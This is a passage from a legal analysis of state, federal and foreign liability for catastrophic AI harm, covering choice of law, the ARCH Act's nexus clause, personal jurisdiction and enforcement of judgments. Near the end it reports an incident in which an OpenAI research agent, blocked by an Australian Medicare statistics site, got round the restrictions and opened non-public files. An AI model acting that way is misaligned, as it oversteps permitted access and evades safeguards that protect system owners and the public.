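A challenger could still ask a court to strike down the law because its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. In *Ross*, the dissenting justices would have let the pork producers' case go ahead, and the American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ends Looming Legal Threat* explains that they would have counted effects outside the state as part of the burden. Justice Barrett thought the pork law's burden was substantial but voted to uphold it because a court couldn't compare its costs with benefits of such a different kind. Avoided deaths and property damage are easier to compare with costs, so a court might weigh the costs and benefits of an AI liability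 law even though it did not do so for the pork producers. The state would have good arguments, since such a law bans no sales and treats local and outside developers alike.

Due process sets a firmer limit. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), Kansas courts had applied Kansas law to claims by gas-royalty owners across the country, about 97 percent of whom had no apparent connection with Kansas. Although Phillips did substantial business in the state, the Supreme Court held that Kansas could not apply its law to claims that had nothing to do with Kansas. A state needs enough contact with the claims that applying its own law is neither arbitrary nor unfair. A death in the state, or the death of a resident, would normally be enough.

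### The ARCH Act's nexus clause

The model bill from the Future of Life Institute has its own rule about which cases it covers. A court must follow its own state's statute on choice of law if the Constitution allows, so the clause would override the usual weighing of connections in the courts of a state that adopted it. Courts elsewhere would keep using their own rules. The clause applies the Act in either of two situations:

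1. One or more residents of the state suffered the catastrophic harm, or it occurred at least partly in the state.
2. The model was deployed to the state, made commercially available there, or accessed from there.

The first limb is mostly an ordinary harm-based rule, and it is constitutionally secure when residents sue over their own injuries. The bill counts deaths wherever they occur, so a state could apply strict liability to three residents' deaths in a disaster that killed a hundred people nationwide. Read literally, though, the bill would also cover claims by the families of the other ninety-seven victims, because one resident's death is enough to trigger it. Due process would probably stop a court from applying it to families and deaths with no connection to the state.

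The first limb already covers any case in which a resident was hurt or part of the harm happened in the state, so the second limb adds only disasters that happened entirely elsewhere and hurt no resident. Because almost every commercial frontier model is available in every state, one small state could, on paper, impose strict liability for a catastrophe on the other side of the world.

For a model trained elsewhere, that is very close to what Kansas tried to do in *Shutts*. The developer does business in the state, but the claim has no connection to the state. The attorney general's civil penalties look even weaker, because the Supreme Court held in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not punish a company in order to change conduct that is lawful in other states. The bill caps these penalties at $5 million per violation, with no cap when the harm is to critical infrastructure.

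The second limb is much easier to defend for a model trained inside the state, because the state has an obvious interest in dangerous work done on its territory. Under the Act, if a court finds one application of a provision invalid, its other applications survive. A court could therefore strike out the second limb for outside developers and leave it in force for local ones. Victims everywhere would then have a reason to sue local developers in that state's courts.

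In the earlier example, a fifth of a developer's $100 million of expected yearly harm falls in the state, and every developer would pay $44 million a year under the first limb alone. If the second limb survived only against local developers, each of them would pay $100 million, while an identical out-of-state firm would still pay $44 million. A local developer would then save $56 million a year by moving the work out of the state. This incentive matters most in a state such as California, where several leading developers are based.

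If courts upheld the second limb against everyone, moving would save nothing, but every developer would have a reason to withdraw from the state. A developer that withdrew completely would go back to paying $44 million or less. Even then the clause might apply, because it also covers a model "accessed from within this State", and a resident can reach a blocked service through a connection routed elsewhere. Deleting the second limb would avoid both problems without taking any protection from the state's residents.

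### Weil's argument about a patchwork

A related complaint is that fifty different state AI laws would overwhelm developers with conflicting duties, which the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued was a reason for a federal moratorium on such laws. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, replied that strict liability avoids this problem. Regulations in two states may require a company to do different things, but strict liability only makes the company pay for harm, so there is no compliance requirement to vary between states. On his account, developers have the same incentive everywhere, which is to make their systems safe enough to justify the liability they create.

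Weil is right about duties. A developer couldn't obey both a state that required it to publish its safety tests and one that required it to keep them secret. But if one state makes it pay for all the harm it causes and another for only 30 percent, it can add up its liability in the two states and choose one level of care for the model it sells in both. Precautions it takes because of the strict state also protect people in the lenient one.

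The amount developers owe can still vary a great deal. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect considerable differences between states because each has its own tort law. They point out that states already differ over when gun manufacturers must pay for mass shootings, and could differ similarly over AI misuse. They also describe product liability, which people often call strict, as a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies from state to state. Where a claimant must show that a model was defective, developers have to work out what each state counts as a defect. That is a compliance question, so Weil's argument fits a purely strict rule like the ARCH Act better than it fits product liability.

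Two bills that don't require proof of carelessness can still treat the same event differently. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that makes a developer pay when its AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor any intermediary who modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. If an AI agent told to start a profitable business stole people's identities on its own initiative, SB 358 would cover their losses. The ARCH Act would not, unless the damage reached catastrophic levels. If a terrorist used a model to shut down a power grid, the ARCH Act would apply and SB 358 would not, because the terrorist intended the harm.

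The ARCH Act would also create small differences in contract law between states. It overrides terms that send disputes to arbitration or choose another state's law, and courts in the enacting state would refuse to enforce a customer's promise to cover the developer's liability under the Act. Another state's courts might enforce the same promise. Developers would have to account for that difference in their contracts, but it wouldn't affect how they train a model.

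None of this gives a developer much reason to move if each state's rule is harm-based. Unequal liability costs do give it a reason to withdraw from the most expensive states, even though the states' duties don't conflict. Weil accepts that there is a case for a federal liability rule, but he thinks the moratorium would have removed state liability without replacing it.

### When home developers harm people abroad

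The EA Forum commenter conceded that American developers would be at a disadvantage abroad if American courts gave foreign victims the stricter American rule. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each cause $50 million of expected harm a year in India, where victims recover 30 percent of their losses. The American company would pay $50 million and the Chinese company $15 million, assuming American courts could not hold the Chinese company liable for harm in India. The American company could avoid the extra $35 million on its Indian business by moving abroad or by leaving the Indian market to its rival.

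Several rules can prevent this. The place-of-injury rule and Rome II's general rule would both apply Indian law to an injury in India, and the second Restatement usually would too. The presumption against applying federal statutes abroad can block the claim altogether, as it did in the European Community's suit against RJR Nabisco. According to *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon*, the Community alleged that managers at the tobacco company's American headquarters had directed a scheme that did harm in Europe. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) explains, the racketeering law's civil claim requires an injury in the United States, even if the scheme was directed from there.

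American judges can also dismiss a case because a foreign court is better suited to hear it, a doctrine called forum non conveniens. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), a plane built in Pennsylvania crashed in Scotland and killed Scottish passengers. The families' representative admitted suing in the United States because its law was more favourable, and Scottish law did not then recognise strict liability for such accidents. The trial judge thought Pennsylvania law would govern the claim against the plane's maker, so the asymmetry that worries critics was a real possibility. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal, ruling that a less favourable foreign law should ordinarily carry little weight. It also thought any extra deterrence from an American trial would probably be insignificant.

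The best-known case of this kind followed the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, when poisonous gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. An Indian company, just over half owned by the American corporation Union Carbide, ran the plant. Victims and the Indian government, acting on their behalf, sued Union Carbide in the United States, arguing that India's courts could not cope with the case. In 1986 a federal judge in New York, John Keenan, dismissed the case so that it could be heard in India. The plant and most of the witnesses and records were there, and he considered India's interest in the disaster much greater than America's. He required Union Carbide to accept the Indian courts' authority and to give up any defence that the claims were too late. He also required it to promise to pay whatever those courts awarded, but the appeals court removed that condition while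 upholding the dismissal. In 1989 Union Carbide settled for $470 million, although India had claimed more than $3 billion.

Indian law governed the case. In December 1986, ruling on a gas leak in Delhi, India's Supreme Court had declared that companies running hazardous industries must pay for accidents however careful they were. Although the settlement therefore isn't evidence that Union Carbide gained from a weaker liability rule, it shows that an American parent company could face foreign victims in a foreign court, under foreign law, and settle for a fraction of what they had asked. After Bhopal, an American company had little reason to fear that American courts would routinely apply American rules to its accidents abroad.

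AI cases may not follow Bhopal as closely. According to a comment to the second Restatement, which Reppy cites, a state where both the conduct and the injury took place will usually have the dominant interest. Judge Keenan saw Bhopal as largely that kind of case, because Indian staff had run the plant. If a model trained in California caused deaths in Mumbai, the engineers and test results would be in California and the decision to release the model would have been made there, so the argument for sending the case to India would be weaker. The victims' law would still usually govern, so the developer would have to defend itself at home but would not normally face its home state's strict liability rule.

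A statute can undo that protection. If California adopted the ARCH Act with its second limb, the Act would direct the state's courts to apply strict liability to the deaths in Mumbai whenever the model was also available in California. Judges could still dismiss some of those cases, but developers couldn't count on it. Limiting the Act to harm in the state or to its residents would remove the disadvantage, but it would also give developers less reason to protect people in India, unless Indian law made them pay.

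## When a court can hear a case against a developer elsewhere

A favourable choice-of-law rule does not help victims if the court lacks personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the developer. The developer can ask such a court to dismiss the case, or ignore the case and rely on courts elsewhere to refuse to enforce the judgment. A harm-based rule therefore treats local and outside developers alike only if the courts where the harm happens can hear claims against both.

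### Suing a company at home

American courts have general jurisdiction over a company where it is at home. Since *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), that has normally meant the state where it is incorporated and the state where it is headquartered. Courts there can hear any claim against it, including claims about events in other countries. If the model that shut down the hospital came from a Texas company, the patients' families could sue in Texas.

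The families may prefer not to sue in Texas. A Texas court would use Texas's choice-of-law rules, and a state that wanted to attract developers could order its courts to apply local law. The families would do better in their own state's courts, if those courts have jurisdiction over the company.

A developer that leaves a strict state escapes that state's general jurisdiction. If it moves from California to Texas, people hurt in Ohio can no longer sue it in California, but Californians hurt in California usually still can, as long as the company keeps doing business there.

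Companies can also consent to a court's power. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), a former railway worker from Virginia sued the railway in Pennsylvania over a cancer he blamed on his work in Ohio and Virginia. A Pennsylvania statute lets the state's courts hear any claim against an outside company that registers to do business there, and the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four. A state with strict liability could copy that statute. But Justice Alito, whose vote the majority needed, suggested that such laws might violate the Commerce Clause. A foreign developer that sold online without registering also would not have consented.

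Developers use contracts to move cases to their home courts. The terms of service of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, send disputes to Texas. In August 2026 a California federal judge refused to enforce those terms against a user of its chatbot, Grok, because the sign-up and chat screens did not display them clearly enough (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). But a Texas judge let xAI continue suing a commentator for having sued it in New York over sexually explicit images of her that she says Grok generated (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). These clauses matter only for claims by users.

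### Suing where the harm happened

Specific jurisdiction covers only claims connected with what the defendant did in the state or aimed at it. A court asks four questions:

1. Does a state statute allow the suit? California's reaches as far as the Constitution permits, while New York's lists particular acts, such as doing business in the state.
2. Did the defendant deliberately do something in the state, or direct something at it?
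3. Does the claim arise out of that conduct, or relate to it?
4. Would it be reasonable to make the defendant fight the case there?

The plaintiff has to establish the connection. In February 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) found it lacked jurisdiction and dismissed antitrust, contract and unfair-competition claims against ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, without considering their merits.

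The second question is the hardest one for claims against foreign companies. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-shearing machine made in England cut off four of Robert Nicastro's fingers in New Jersey. The manufacturer had sold its machines through an American distributor in Ohio, and no more than four had reached New Jersey. Six justices ruled that he could not sue the manufacturer there, but for different reasons. Four thought the manufacturer had to target New Jersey itself, not just the United States as a whole. The other two thought the number of sales was too small, and declined to set a rule for companies that sell to the whole world through a website.

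Hurting someone who lives in a state does not count as targeting the state. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), a police officer at Atlanta's airport seized about $97,000 in cash from two gamblers on their way to Nevada, where they had a home. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they could not sue him in Nevada, because he had acted entirely in Georgia and their home was his only connection with Nevada. The Court said in a footnote that it was not deciding how online conduct creates contacts with a state.

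In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian used his phone to buy clothes from a shop whose payments were processed by Shopify, a Canadian company. He alleged that Shopify had secretly installed tracking software on his phone and sold his data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let him sue in California. It dropped its earlier requirement that an online company treat the state differently from other places, so a company that knowingly installs tracking software on devices in California can be sued there even if it does the same everywhere. The old requirement would have protected many AI developers, because chatbots are usually available everywhere on the same terms. Courts in other parts of the country do not have to follow *Briskin*.

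The required link between a claim and the defendant's business in a state is looser than it once seemed. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), one person had died in a Ford Explorer in Montana, and another had been injured in a Crown Victoria in Minnesota. Ford had first sold both cars in other states, as Jacobson's *Getting “Arising out of” Right* (2022) explains, so it argued that its business in Montana and Minnesota had not caused the accidents. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, as Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules Against Ford in Personal Jurisdiction Battle* (2021) describes. A claim may also "relate to" the defendant's business in the state, and Ford had advertised, sold and repaired the same models in both states for years.

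There must still be some link between the claim and the state. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court held that people from other states could not sue a drug company in California merely because it sold the same drug to Californians. The National Law Review's *Forum Contacts Must be Linked to Alleged Trade Secret Misappropriation* reports a similar result from October 2026. Flux Drive, a company, sued in Colorado, accusing a former engineer who lived there of passing its technology to a Chinese manufacturer with the help of two people in Illinois. The pair had contacted him in Colorado and sent $23,000 to his bank account there, which showed that they had directed activity at the state. But nothing connected the messages or the money with the alleged theft, so the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claims against them.

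*Bristol-Myers* also makes the ARCH Act's broadest provision, its second limb, harder to enforce against outside developers. The second limb would apply strict liability to a disaster elsewhere if the model was merely available in the state. A local developer would have to answer those claims, because the state has general jurisdiction over it. An outside developer could usually have them dismissed, because neither the deaths nor the victims had any connection with its business there. Like the limits on choice of law, these limits on jurisdiction could leave the second limb as a burden on local developers alone.

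The fourth question, about reasonableness, rarely defeats a claim by an injured resident. It mattered in *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), where a motorcycle tyre failed in California, killing one person and injuring another. The Taiwanese tyre maker settled, then tried to recover its costs in California from Asahi, the Japanese company that had made the valve. Eight justices agreed that California had too little interest in a dispute between two foreign companies to make Asahi defend itself so far from home. The Court split evenly on whether Asahi's knowledge that its valves would reach California was enough contact with the state.

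A developer sued under the ARCH Act could face the same problem as the Taiwanese tyre maker. If an American and a foreign developer both contributed to a model, victims could collect all their damages from the American developer, which would then have to recover the foreign developer's share. An American company would have a stronger claim to an American court's help than the tyre maker had, but it would still have to show that the foreign developer had directed some of its conduct at the state.

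### What Congress can do that a state cannot

After *Nicastro*, a foreign company can spread its American sales so thinly that no single state's courts can hear a claim against it. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 4(k)(2) partly closes that gap. If a claim arises under federal law and no state's courts have jurisdiction over the defendant, a federal court may count the defendant's contacts with the whole country. A foreign developer with 300 paying American customers, six in each state, might be beyond the reach of every state's courts but within reach of a federal court on a federal claim.

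Nicastro could not use the rule because he was suing under New Jersey law. Victims suing only under a state's version of the ARCH Act could not use it either. If Congress passed a liability statute, victims could use the rule for claims under that statute.

Congress can probably go further. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), Americans injured in terrorist attacks in Israel, and relatives of those killed, sued the PLO and the Palestinian Authority in New York. A 2019 statute treated them as having consented to jurisdiction if they took specified actions, such as paying people who had attacked Americans. An appeals court held that this was unfair to the defendants, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

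The Court's reasoning depends on which constitutional amendment applies. The Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts the states, requires a defendant to have enough contact with a state before its courts can hear the case. The Court refused to read the same requirement into the almost identical words of the Fifth Amendment, which restricts the federal government. A state that claims jurisdiction too broadly intrudes on the authority of other states, but the federal government has power over the whole country and over foreign relations.

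The Court did not define the limits of federal power. It left open whether a federal court must still ask if hearing the case would be reasonable, as in *Asahi*. According to Howe, who covers the Court for SCOTUSblog, Justice Thomas would have held that the Fifth Amendment sets no territorial limit. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules On Fifth Amendment Due Process Analysis* (2025) stresses that the decision concerned cases in which a federal statute authorises jurisdiction.

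Congress could make developers liable for catastrophic harm in the United States and give federal courts jurisdiction over any developer whose model caused it. Such a case would in one way have a closer connection with the country than *Fuld*, where the attacks happened abroad. But the 2019 statute in *Fuld* named two organisations, gave them notice of what would count as consent to jurisdiction, and served a particular foreign policy. A small foreign laboratory that had never dealt with an American would have a better argument that the suit was unfair. Congress could make jurisdiction easier to defend by limiting the new statute to large developers and listing the conduct that triggers jurisdiction, such as letting agents act on computers in the United States.

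The statute would have to grant this jurisdiction expressly. In the Colorado case, the plaintiff sued partly under a federal trade-secrets law, but that law does not authorise courts to summon defendants from anywhere in the country. The company therefore had to meet the ordinary test for Colorado. A federal AI law with the same omission would leave victims relying on Rule 4(k)(2), which applies only when no state has jurisdiction.

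*Fuld* doesn't help a state that acts alone, because no state legislature can relax the Fourteenth Amendment's limits on jurisdiction. It also doesn't open federal courts to every foreign dispute. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*, the federal appeals court in Washington has since upheld the dismissal of racketeering claims against three companies in a suit between foreign parties about events abroad.

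### Four developers

The table gives the likely answers when victims sue over harm in their own state. The last column assumes a federal statute that expressly authorises jurisdiction.

| Developer | Claim under the state's law | Claim under the federal statute |
|---|---|---|
| Based in another US state and selling in the victims' state | Settled for users, arguable for strangers | Settled |
| Foreign, selling a chatbot or paid access to users in the state | Nearly settled for users, arguable for strangers | Nearly settled |
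| Foreign, only publishing an open-weight model | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Foreign, with no customers in the state, whose agent breaks into a computer there | Arguable | Arguable, but stronger |

If the American developer sells subscriptions in Ohio and its chatbot injures an Ohio subscriber, an Ohio court can hear the claim. The hospital's patients have a harder argument, because the criminal may have used the model from another state. They would rely on *Ford* and argue that the developer sells the same model to thousands of people and businesses in their state. The developer would answer that the drivers in *Ford* were using the cars in the states where they sued, whereas the criminal didn't use the model in the patients' state. If the developer won that argument, the patients' families could still sue it in its home state, though the court there would be friendlier to it.

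The few rulings on American AI companies have depended on how much business the defendant did locally. When newspaper publishers sued Perplexity, a Californian AI search company, in New York, they pointed to its hiring there, its promoters on college campuses, its advertising in Times Square and a page inviting users to "Discover New York". Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc v Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) records Perplexity's reply that none of this had enough to do with the publishers' claims. The judge let the case stay in New York. A California court dismissed a 2024 suit brought by Jobiak, an AI recruitment company, over data scraping because the court lacked jurisdiction, but it allowed Jobiak to amend its claims, according to the National Law Review's *Court Dismisses AI Scraping Claim, But Grants Leave to Amend* (2024).

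A foreign developer that charges customers in Ohio each month knows where they are and profits from them, so it is in nearly the same position as the American company on users' claims. The word "nearly" is in the table because the Supreme Court has never ruled on contacts made purely online, and it set the question aside again in *Ford*. Selling through intermediaries weakens the case for jurisdiction. The law firm Reed Smith announced that it had won the dismissal of product-liability suits against a Chinese electric-vehicle manufacturer in Arizona in December 2025 and later in Idaho. The Arizona court found that the company had not deliberately sought business in the state and that the claim was unrelated to the contacts it did have there. A Chinese developer whose model reached Ohio only through an American cloud company would make the same argument.

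No American court appears to have decided whether it has jurisdiction over DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that offers a chatbot and also publishes open-weight models. The answer might be different for the chatbot than for the models. An Ohioan harmed while using the chatbot could point to a service that DeepSeek runs and supplies to people in Ohio. Someone harmed by a copy of an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer would have much less to connect DeepSeek to the state.

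A developer that publishes a model directs it at the whole world. It earns nothing from the download and may not know where the model went, particularly if another company hosts the file. The developer can foresee that a popular model will reach Ohio, but foreseeability alone has not been enough for jurisdiction since *World-Wide Volkswagen v. Woodson* (1980), which held that a New York car dealer could not be sued in Oklahoma, where a customer had crashed. A plaintiff would therefore look for other ties to the state, such as paid support for businesses there or a partnership with a local firm. Under a federal statute, she could add up such ties across the country and argue that weaker ones are enough under *Fuld*.

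Strict liability in one state is likely to miss some foreign publishers of open-weight models because its courts cannot hear the cases against them, even if a judgment could be collected. A developer based in that state has no comparable protection if it publishes such a model, so the objection that liability would drive development elsewhere has the most legal support in this situation.

Against the last developer, victims can draw on older cases about human hackers. In *MacDermid v. Deiter* (2012), an employee in Canada copied confidential files from her company's servers in Connecticut. A federal appeals court allowed the company to sue her in Connecticut, partly because she knew that the servers were there. But an AI agent's developer may not have known which computer the agent would enter, or wanted it to enter any. The developer could argue that its only contact with the state was an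 accident.

The task the developer gave the agent would then matter. If the developer told the agent to collect information from Ohio's government, the court could treat the visit to Ohio's computers as the developer's own act, even though the developer had not planned the break-in. If the agent wandered there while solving an unrelated problem, the connection looks more like chance. *Briskin* favours the victims either way, because it concerned software that a company sent into someone's device, but Shopify intended what its software did. Courts have not yet decided whether a developer can deliberately direct conduct at a place that its agent chose.

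### Courts in other countries

When another country tightens its law, American developers are the ones serving its residents from abroad. Two copyright cases against OpenAI show how foreign courts have dealt with a developer in that position.

Canadian news publishers sued ten OpenAI companies in Ontario, alleging that OpenAI copied their articles from the web to train its models. None of the companies had a physical presence in the province. In November 2025 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, a trial-level court, kept six of them in the case, relying on OpenAI's collection of data from Canadian websites, its advertising and its contracts with Ontario customers. It released the other four, which had not been shown to be involved in the relevant business (*Toronto Star Newspapers et al v. OpenAI et al*, 2025).

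Sookman (2025), a Canadian commentator on technology law, argued that the judge had overlooked later Supreme Court of Canada decisions, which he reads as requiring a company to be physically present in a place to count as carrying on business there. The Ontario Court of Appeal took a different view in November 2026. Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court had warned against relying on a mere virtual presence but had never decided when online trade would be enough. The Court of Appeal held that advertising to people in Ontario, contracting there and licensing products to them met the test at this early stage. It also let the case proceed against parent companies that may have profited from their subsidiaries' conduct.

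OpenAI also lost its argument that American courts were better placed to hear the case. The publishers had to show only a good arguable case, and neither court decided whether Canadian copyright law covers copying done in the United States. Canadian courts do turn away claims with weak local links. In 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada held by five votes to four that an Ontario family could not sue Italian companies in Ontario over a water-taxi accident in Italy, even though they had arranged the trip through a credit-card contract made there. The majority found that the contract had no real connection with the dispute (Torys, *Supreme Court clarifies test for taking jurisdiction over defendants outside Canada*, 2025). A hospital attack in Toronto would have a much closer connection with Ontario than that accident did.

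In July 2026, the Delhi High Court considered a more direct version of the relocation argument in a suit by ANI, an Indian news agency, against OpenAI over the training of its models and ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI argued that it had trained the models on servers outside India and that its terms of use sent disputes to San Francisco. According to Kaur (2026), in *ANI v. OpenAI*, the court answered that OpenAI aimed its service at Indian users and that ChatGPT had produced the disputed answers in India. The court considered storing the articles on American servers only the last step in a process that began with access to material from India. If that step were decisive, it reasoned, a company could avoid Indian law by putting its servers abroad.

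Only part of the Indian court's reasoning would carry over to injuries. Indian copyright law lets owners sue where they have their own place of business, and accident victims cannot use that provision. But the court also relied on the general rule that a claim can go ahead where part of its cause arose, which would cover deaths in an Indian hospital. Although OpenAI lost on jurisdiction, the judge found that its training was probably lawful and refused to order it to stop. Geist (2026), in *From CCH to ChatGPT*, expects an appeal.

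These decisions support the argument that a country acting alone can make outside developers answer for harm there, at least when they sell to its residents. The companies involved had local customers and assets worth protecting, and they chose to appear and argue. Neither court had to address the questions raised by an open-weight publisher with no dealings in Ontario or Delhi.

A recent incident in Australia resembles the fourth developer's case, except that OpenAI has Australian customers. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's researchers were testing an agent by having it research public spending on medicines. Services Australia's website for Medicare statistics blocked some of its requests, and the agent got around the restrictions. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI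 said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The Australian government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents and began a forensic inquiry with the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned of legal consequences. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, so a lawsuit might recover little.

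An Australian court could probably hear a case against OpenAI. Australia's Federal Court Rules allow claimants to serve a foreign defendant when the damage happened in Australia, and OpenAI had given its agent questions about Australia to answer. But the government first had to learn that there was someone to sue. Its own systems missed the intrusion. OpenAI found it on 11 August but did not report it until 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in an email to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will also cover why Australia failed to detect it. If a foreign developer had kept quiet about a similar intrusion, the government might never have identified a defendant.

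## Collecting from a developer abroad, or keeping it out of the market

If a developer doesn't pay a court judgment, the victims have to find property it owns and ask a court with power over that property to seize it. The court can take money from the developer's bank accounts, or order its customers to pay the victims what they owe the developer. A harm-based rule therefore puts real pressure on an outside developer only if it has property a cooperative court can reach or business it wants to keep.

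### Between American states

The full faith and credit clause of the US Constitution requires each state's courts to honour the judgments of the others. If the families of the hospital patients win $400 million in the state that adopted strict liability, and the developer keeps its money in Texas, the families can file the judgment in Texas and collect there. The Texas court may check that the first court had jurisdiction, unless the developer has already argued that point and lost. It cannot reconsider whether the developer should have been held liable.

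The Full Faith and Credit Clause applies even when the second state dislikes the law behind the judgment. The National Constitution Center gives the example of *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), in which the Supreme Court held that a state where gambling is a crime must still enforce another state's judgment on a gambling debt. FindLaw's *Judicial Proceedings Under the Full Faith and Credit Clause* adds that a judgment remains valid elsewhere even if the defendant, after receiving the court papers, leaves the state with all its property. A developer that moves from California to Texas but keeps selling in California can therefore still have California judgments enforced against it.

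Since *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court has treated judgments that punish a wrong against the state as outside the Full Faith and Credit Clause. Texas might therefore refuse to enforce the civil penalties that the ARCH Act lets an attorney general seek, though it would have to enforce judgments for victims' damages.

### Between countries

Countries have no duty to enforce one another's court judgments unless they sign a treaty. In the United States, state law usually decides whether to enforce a foreign judgment, and most states have adopted one of two model statutes, dating from 1962 and 2005. Under both, a court enforces a foreign judgment for money unless a listed objection applies, such as that the foreign court lacked jurisdiction or that the judgment offends the state's public policy. Neither statute covers foreign fines.

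These statutes matter when another country tightens its law and the developer is American. If French families won damages from a Californian developer and tried to collect in California, the court there would consider whether the French court had jurisdiction, but not whether strict liability was wise. The 2005 statute accepts several grounds for jurisdiction, including a local office that handled the business in dispute, and it lets courts accept others. A developer that only sold subscriptions from California could argue that the French court lacked jurisdiction.

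A law written to make foreign companies lose may fail this review. In 2000 Nicaragua passed a law for banana workers who blamed a pesticide for making them sterile. It presumed that the pesticide was the cause and made the companies deposit large sums before they could defend themselves. In 2009 a federal judge in Florida refused to enforce a $97 million judgment against Dole and Dow Chemical under this law, and an appeals court upheld his decision. Congress could also pass a law protecting American AI companies from foreign judgments. In 2010 it barred American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech.

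American judgments can also go unenforced abroad, even in friendly countries. Cape, an English company, supplied asbestos to a factory in Texas whose workers fell ill. Cape did not defend the case, and a Texas court awarded more than 200 of the workers over $15 million. In *Adams v. Cape Industries* (1990), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment because Cape was not present in the United States when the workers sued and had not accepted the Texas court's authority. English courts still apply that test to American judgments, so a developer that sold to Americans from London and kept nothing in the United States could rely on it to resist enforcement in England.

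A treaty could replace these rules. The existing one is the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), drafted by the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental body. It requires members to enforce each other's civil judgments only if they meet one of its listed conditions. For deaths, injuries and damage to physical property, the main condition is that "the act or omission directly causing such harm occurred" in the country whose court gave the judgment, wherever the harm happened.

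That is nearly the opposite of what a harm-based rule needs. If a model trained and run in Britain kills patients in Lyon, the act took place in Britain, so a French judgment probably doesn't qualify on this ground. The families could argue that the act directly causing the deaths was an AI agent's break-in at the hospital, which occurred in Lyon. The judgment could also qualify if the developer was based in France, had a branch there that was not a separate company, or defended the case without disputing jurisdiction in time. Otherwise, the families depend on British law, which protected Cape.

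The convention also excludes privacy claims, and its condition for harm covers only physical damage, so a business that lost money or data could not rely on that condition. Courts may refuse to enforce punitive damages, and a member may declare that it won't apply the convention to a particular subject. A treaty of the kind Weil proposes, in which countries enforce each other's liability judgments, would have to cover judgments from the place where the harm happened.

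Membership is a larger obstacle. According to HCCH (2026), the convention bound 33 of the organisation's members in June 2026: the European Union and all its member states except Denmark, together with Britain, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States signed in March 2022, but HCCH's status table (2025) shows no ratification. China does not appear in the table, although China Justice Observer's *China and HCCH Judgments Convention in 2019* reports that it sent the largest delegation to the drafting, with 21 delegates. For now, the convention does not help Americans hurt by a Chinese developer.

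### Chinese courts

Without a treaty, a Chinese court enforces a foreign judgment only if it finds reciprocity, meaning that the other country would enforce a Chinese judgment. For years Chinese courts usually found no reciprocity with the United States. In January 2022 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest, relaxed the test. According to The Legal 500, a guide for lawyers, reciprocity now exists if the foreign country's law would permit enforcement of Chinese judgments, if the two countries have reached an understanding, or if either has made a commitment through diplomatic channels. Most American states meet the first condition because their statutes apply to judgments from any country.

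Chinese courts have since recognised large American judgments. Han Kun Law Offices, a firm that acted in the case, reports that a Chinese court recognised a Delaware judgment for more than $44 million in damages for securities fraud. The firm calls it the first American judgment that a Chinese court recognised on the ground that American law would allow recognition of Chinese judgments. The proceedings began in 2019 and took seven years. ip fray's *Chinese court enforces $73 million U.S. judgment* (2025) reports another case. Chinese courts recognised and enforced 972 foreign judgments in 2025, according to a Supreme People's Court report summarised by the law firm JTN (2026). That total covers judgments of every kind, so it is weak evidence about large awards against technology companies.

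A strict-liability judgment over an AI disaster would be harder to enforce in China than a fraud judgment. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) says that Chinese courts look more closely at default judgments, which courts give when the defendant doesn't appear, and describes a Guangzhou court that enforced American judgments except for the punitive damages. Chinese law also lets courts refuse a judgment that harms the country's sovereignty, security or public interest. A billion-dollar award against a leading Chinese AI company might well face that objection, though no court has ruled on such a case. American victims now have some chance of collecting from a developer in China, but they would be unwise to count on it.

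### Ten years to collect from Taishan

American victims of a Chinese manufacturer have had more success by threatening its business in the United States. In the mid-2000s, builders put Chinese plasterboard into thousands of American homes. Some of it gave off sulphur gases that corroded wiring and appliances, and residents complained of breathing trouble. In 2009 the federal courts gathered the lawsuits before Judge Eldon Fallon in New Orleans. The German-owned Knauf group, whose Chinese factory had made some of the board, defended itself in court and later agreed, in December 2011, to a settlement valued at $800 million or more.

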